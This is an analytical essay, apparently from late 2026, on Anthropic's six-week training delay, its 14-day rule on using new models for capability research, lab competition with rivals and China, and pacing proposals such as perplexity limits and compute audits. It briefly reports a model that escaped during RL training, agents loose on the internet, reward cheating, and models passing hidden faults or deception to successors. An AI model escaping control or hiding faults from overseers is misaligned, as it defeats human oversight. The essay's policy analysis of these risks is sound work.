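Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. In the spring, by contrast, it had mainly borrowed product engineers for its security effort.

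Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 people transferred were about 2% of the staff. Moving them could slow research by more than 2%, because they are a larger share of the technical teams and because senior leaders decide what everyone else tries next. But the delay makes some of them easier to spare, since a pretraining team whose run has moved to January has less urgent work in December than it had expected. Keeping them on security work after the run starts would slow research more, and Anthropic has not said how long the transfers will last.

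### The 14-day rule

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capability. During that time, nobody may use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but staff may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and he wants a law requiring all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

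The delay is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, explains the concern. The company was handing a growing share of AI development to its models, and it thought this trend, if it continued far enough, would lead to a model that could design its own successor. If a model with a hidden fault does much of that work, it may pass the fault on before anyone notices.

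Many tasks fit on both sides of the line between safety work and capability research.

| Use of the new model | Why it could count as safety work | Why it could count as capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty RL environments | Models stop earning rewards for cheating | Training wastes less computing, so models learn faster |
| Making monitors cheaper to run | The lab can monitor more of its work | The lab can use the spare chips for training |
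| Replacing outside software | Weights become harder to steal | The same software trains the next model |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Researchers may find signs of deception | They may also find ways to improve the model |

Anthropic could avoid these arguments by barring all research with the new model for 14 days. That rule would be easy to check, but it would delay the safety researchers the wait is meant to help. Or it could allow the work in the table but keep the results out of training until the 14 days have passed. For example, staff could repair an RL environment on the third day, but no model would train on it until the fifteenth.

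The rule also depends on when training ends. Labs save checkpoints throughout a run, and one saved a month before the end may already be better than any earlier model. If the wait covers only the finished model, researchers could use that checkpoint without breaking the rule.

METR's review of Anthropic provides a basis for roughly estimating how much the rule slows research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI, according to techtrenches.dev, a blog by a software engineer who works with coding agents. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If five new models in a year (an assumed number) contributed equally, each raised the pace by about 12%, since 1.12 to the fifth power is roughly 1.8.

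On those figures, Anthropic loses a little under two days of research when its staff go without a new model for 14 days, or about nine days a year for five models. The true loss is probably smaller, because staff also used AI much more over the year, which would account for some of the gain, and because Anthropic has to examine a new model before clearing it for internal use anyway. If that examination takes ten days, the rule adds only four. The estimate is also very uncertain, because METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

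### The prospectus and the essay

Amodei's essay calls for limits on how fast models can help to build their successors, but in an amended version of the prospectus, Anthropic presents the same process as a reason to buy the shares, writing that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Anthropic believed that this and other internal uses of Claude were "continuously accelerating our pace of development", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the filing, the company also warns that using AI to build AI could be a considerable safety risk, which it expects to manage.

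The 14-day rule slows this process but doesn't stop it. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every 73 days, or five a year, the wait takes up 19% of the time before the next model arrives, and researchers can use the current one for whatever they like during the other 81%.

| Subject | Prospectus | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Purpose | Protecting weights and intellectual property from theft | Protection from theft and better alignment |
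| Effect on the company | May fall behind less cautious rivals and earn revenue later | A substantial delay when leading US labs are only months apart |
| Models that help build their successors | Faster development and a stronger market position | A waiting period now and legal limits later |

The two accounts of the delay are consistent but differ a good deal in emphasis. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the core business plan was for models to improve their successors, and the company treated slowing down as something the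 whole industry would have to do together. The essay five weeks later might have surprised an investor who had read only the prospectus.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. WPXI reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. This is weak evidence against Heath's view that markets would react strongly, and presumably badly, if a listed company stopped work. Investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes.

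### What the delay may have cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it expects to lose, how much later the new model will reach customers, or how much research time the new restrictions take. It has also given no figure for the security it gained, such as how much longer a thief would now need to copy the weights.

Idle chips are probably a small part of the delay's cost. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers and must pay whether or not it trains a model. But while pretraining is on hold, it can use many of those chips to serve customers, improve existing models or run smaller experiments.

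The lost revenue could matter more. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so the business depends heavily on new releases. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about $780 million. Anthropic may recover some of that later, unless customers have moved to a rival.

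The model may also arrive less than six weeks late. If better methods still halve the computing needed to train a model every eight months, as they did until 2023, six weeks of progress would cut the computing for a training run by about 11%. A run that would have taken 90 days would take about 80, so Anthropic would recover about ten of the 42 days it lost. It would recover fewer if the researchers who would have found those improvements had moved to security.

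### Whether outsiders can check

The blogger at techtrenches.dev argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. They never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic released the products that bring in money this quarter as usual, including two new models on November 9.

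The best reply, which the blogger accepts, is that lying in a prospectus is legally dangerous. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over a false statement in an essay, they would have to show intent or recklessness. Anthropic also made the statement in October, before the original start date, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to explain a missed date. The company very likely had a plan and changed it.

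The filing says the delay lasts more than a month, but the November and January dates, the work on alignment and the 14-day rule come only from the essay. The legal risk also doesn't show whether Anthropic could have started in November. If chips had arrived late or the data had needed another month of work, the company could truthfully say it had chosen to wait for better security and still have given up very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says of the company's record that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

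Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had asked in September for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow down (Fortune (2026)). Much of the checking would take little work. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, and one of them could read the dated plan for the training run, confirm that the main requirements were ready in November, and report when the run began. The evaluator would need to see the schedule but not the training methods.

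An evaluator could check part of the 14-day rule in a similar way, because a lab can record which accounts and projects use a model. According to techtrenches.dev, the essay suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. Judging the purpose of a job is harder than counting days, and an evaluator would need written rules for the uses in the table above.

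The decision to end the delay is the hardest to check. The teams that Anthropic reassigned in the spring had strict exit criteria, but the test Amodei has described for January is whether the company is satisfied with its progress. Managers who want to start the run will find that test easier to pass than a written list of requirements, such as a successful defence against a simulated theft or a fixed maximum rate at which data can leave the cluster. Anthropic could show such a list to an evaluator before January and still keep the details secret from thieves.

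## Late 2026: how much ground a slower lab loses to rivals

The usual argument against strict controls is that a lab that slows down alone will lose its lead to a less careful rival. Kaplan made a version of this argument in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic's six-week delay was "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

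### Six weeks out of a three-month lead

If a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and starts its next model six weeks late, it loses about 46% of its lead, assuming the rival keeps its pace and the delayed lab recovers none of the time. The same delay would take about 23% of a six-month lead. On those assumptions, a lab with a three-month lead would still be ahead after two such delays but would fall behind after a third.

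The lab will probably recover some of the lost time. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected them to offset part of the delay, but not all of it. If methods still improve as fast as they did until 2023, the training run will be about ten days shorter, which reduces the loss from 42 days to about 32.

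Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates a far smaller loss. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he projects that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay.

| Lead over the rival | Nothing recovered (42 days lost) | Shorter training run (32 days lost) | Lifland's projection (2.5 days lost) |
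|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 35% | 3% |
| 6 months | 23% | 18% | 1% |
| 12 months | 12% | 9% | Under 1% |

Amodei is concerned with competition for customers, and a customer choosing between Claude and its competitors next spring will notice if the new Claude is a month late. Lifland is asking when AI will reach much later milestones, and one late training run has little effect on those if the research behind it never stopped. The argument about losing the lead is therefore stronger when applied to sales than to who first builds a dangerous system.

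Controls that slow research continuously could set a lab back more than a single late run would. In Lifland's projections, waiting 14 days before letting each new model help with research, and doing so for years, delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each wait is a third as long as Anthropic's delay, but the lab repeats it with every model.

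### What rivals did while others paused

The other assumption is that rivals keep their pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google kept selling new models, but they are poor evidence about its research, because labs train models well before releasing them. Anthropic released two models in November even though it had already decided to delay the one after them.

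In August, when OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the payments news site PYMNTS ran the story under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But by mid-September Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited that delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

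His position is reasonable if each lab can recognize its own dangers in time. OpenAI's record in the summer counts against that, because its staff saw agents on the internet nearly eight weeks before they understood what was happening. Meta would also gain ground if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and it did not.

OpenAI also slowed down, pausing once in the summer and again in September. If it lost as much time as Anthropic, neither fell behind the other, and only Google, Meta and the Chinese labs gained ground on them. The 46% therefore probably overstates how much ground Anthropic lost to OpenAI in the second half of the year, though it may be about right for the ground lost to Google.

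Amodei believes that rivals will often follow a careful lab. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when the careful lab is ahead, but concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent when it isn't. This weakens the case against slowing down, since a lab that fell to second place would keep some of its influence. The evidence for the effect is mostly his own account. Altman did match Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators within a day, but making a promise is easier than slowing down.

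### What Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos

Anthropic once described how much of a lead it gave up by delaying a release. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

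He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and he listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He had a strong incentive to make the sacrifice sound large. "A significant chunk" of "several months" could mean anything from three or four weeks to most of the four months.

Withholding a finished model also set Anthropic back less than an equally long delay in training would have. A lab that holds back a release loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research. A four-month hold on a release might therefore set research back less than a six-week pause in training.

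By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was at most about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, and four months after anyone could buy access to it. Amodei's critics could take this as proof that leads are short whatever a lab does. It could equally mean that Chinese labs caught up quickly because they could study the released model.

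### How far Chinese labs depend on American ones

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to estimate how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones. The answer matters because Amodei and others oppose a full pause partly because they fear China would pull ahead. If Chinese labs advance by copying, they will have less to copy when American labs slow down.

The newsletter puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. The first figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by their public release dates. The second relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which worked it out from computing power:

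1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing in the past, that advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation from American models wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on a small amount of evidence, including experiments by DeepSeek.

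ChinaTalk adjusts both figures. American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release quickly, so the author would add two months to the real lead. The author also thinks followers benefit from more than distillation. They can wait for datasets and RL environments to fall to a fraction of the original price, hear about techniques that already work, or steal them. Together, the two adjustments imply that Chinese labs would trail by 15 months or more on their own, longer than the headline figure. The estimates are rough enough that a difference of two months would not be surprising.

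They may also be going out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skills, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. In September, Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude, which ran to 151 million exchanges, targeted software engineering.

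IFP's numbers suggest that each doubling of computing is worth roughly 3.25 months, assuming all four doublings in a sixteenfold increase are worth the same. An American lab that gave up half its research computing would therefore fall back by about that much.

ChinaTalk concludes from figures like these that limits on American labs' computing, or on their use of AI to do research, would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead over China at all. If American labs kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it. This assumes that the labs can keep the models private, but an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

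Most of this reasoning applies only if the American labs slow down together. When Anthropic alone delays a model, a Chinese lab can copy OpenAI's or Google's instead, and American rivals lose nothing. ChinaTalk's estimates therefore support national rules much better than they support one lab's decision to wait.

### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose even though the company was giving up part of its lead. They gained about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45.

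The rise proves little. Index funds had to buy that day, and the shares had already gained about 11% the previous Friday, before the essay existed, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, though the company did not confirm them and some experts dismissed them.

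The stock was also volatile. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $121.04 on December 3, a rise of 64% in eight days. Only a small part of the company's shares trade freely, which makes such swings more likely. With swings this large, nobody can isolate the effect of a six-week delay that the prospectus had already disclosed.

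### Common standards and a legal waiting period

The obvious way to keep a slower lab from losing ground is to make its rivals slow down too. If every lab must meet the same standard before it trains a larger model, none of them gains by skipping the work. Policy can also systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies, which IFP wants any new rules to avoid.

On November 30, OpenAI called for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

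The main objection is that the proposal doesn't yet limit anything. Tech Trenches points out that it has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay. That description is a little harsh on a document meant to start a negotiation, but a lab could sign it today without changing its plans.

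Amodei's proposed law, a 60-to-90-day version of the 14-day rule, is more concrete. It would cover any model with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. It would bind Anthropic and its rivals, and the delay would be easy to measure. Lifland projects that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

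The law's effect depends heavily on how it defines "significantly". If it applied only to models at least 10% better than the last one on some agreed scale, a lab could make eight improvements of 9% each, roughly doubling its models' capability, without ever having to wait. Lifland's projection assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. A law written that way would be much harder to evade, but a lab that updates its models every few weeks would always be in a waiting period.

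### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed on November 22 that labs quantify the threshold by agreeing on limits measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. He published some of OpenAI's previously private measurements, taken on the company's internal code.

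The third column below gives the probability a model typically assigns to the token that actually comes next. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
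| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Labs can apply the measure to a base model before any further training, so it could give them an early warning. Small changes in its value have also come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki proposes that labs agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better method of oversight than reading a model's reasoning. He thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce a burst of pretraining advances too fast for work on monitoring to keep up.

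Pachocki lists the weaknesses, the most serious of which is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A lab that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models by putting all its effort into reinforcement learning. The model that escaped on September 20 was in the middle of such training. Labs also train and test on different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare.

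IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Still, competitors can see where OpenAI stands from its published perplexity measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

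### Auditing how labs use their chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would limit how labs use their computing power instead of what their models can do. A lab would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many hours it took. It would sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't, then publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Once labs could trust one another's figures, they would move computing power away from capabilities research.

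| Use of computing | Illustrative lab today | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The audit would help outsiders tell whether a delay had happened, which they could not do with Anthropic's. The reallocation also lets a lab earn money from the chips it takes off research, if customers want that much more computing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI.

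In their example, capabilities research shrinks by a factor of about 3.4. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would set the lab back almost six months, which is most of the lead over China as Epoch measures it. The true loss would be smaller if Chinese labs had less to copy as a result, and larger if the cap stayed in place while Chinese labs bought more chips.

The main difficulty is deciding which computing jobs count toward the cap. Larsen and Dean would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities, which could include repairing a faulty RL environment or making a monitor cheaper to run. They admit that this is hard to define crisply and that they are not very confident in any particular detail. A cap also doesn't stop labs from learning to do more with the same chips. Someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought perplexity would be a better basis for a cap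 than computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they are far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so careful pacing at home cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

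Protesters have taken the same view. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI systems to build their successors, Nolan reports. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei answers that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese labs depend on American ones, there is room for a slowdown much longer than six weeks, though probably not for the years Lifland wants.

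Some critics worry more about regulators than about the race between labs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the large labs to write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a three-month wait, but a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier might not.

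Amodei's law would still pose a risk to newcomers, although it would apply only to labs at or near the frontier. A company could grow for years before it had to comply, but would then face the full expense of compliance just as it began to challenge the leaders.

A leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington gives some reason to doubt the suspicion that the company wants a powerful regulator. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company hoping to use the government against its rivals would probably have made models easier to halt. But the draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, which Anthropic has to follow. The company later said it would revise that part.

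IFP takes the fear of misuse seriously and makes it a test for any new policy. It would not slow anything until AI research crossed a defined danger threshold, and would then move people and computing towards safety work and wider use of existing models. Until then, it wants the government to lengthen the American lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, acting against distillation, and protecting model weights better. A lab that spends six weeks making its weights harder to steal loses some of its lead over American rivals, but it may prevent a foreign rival from catching up by far more than six weeks.
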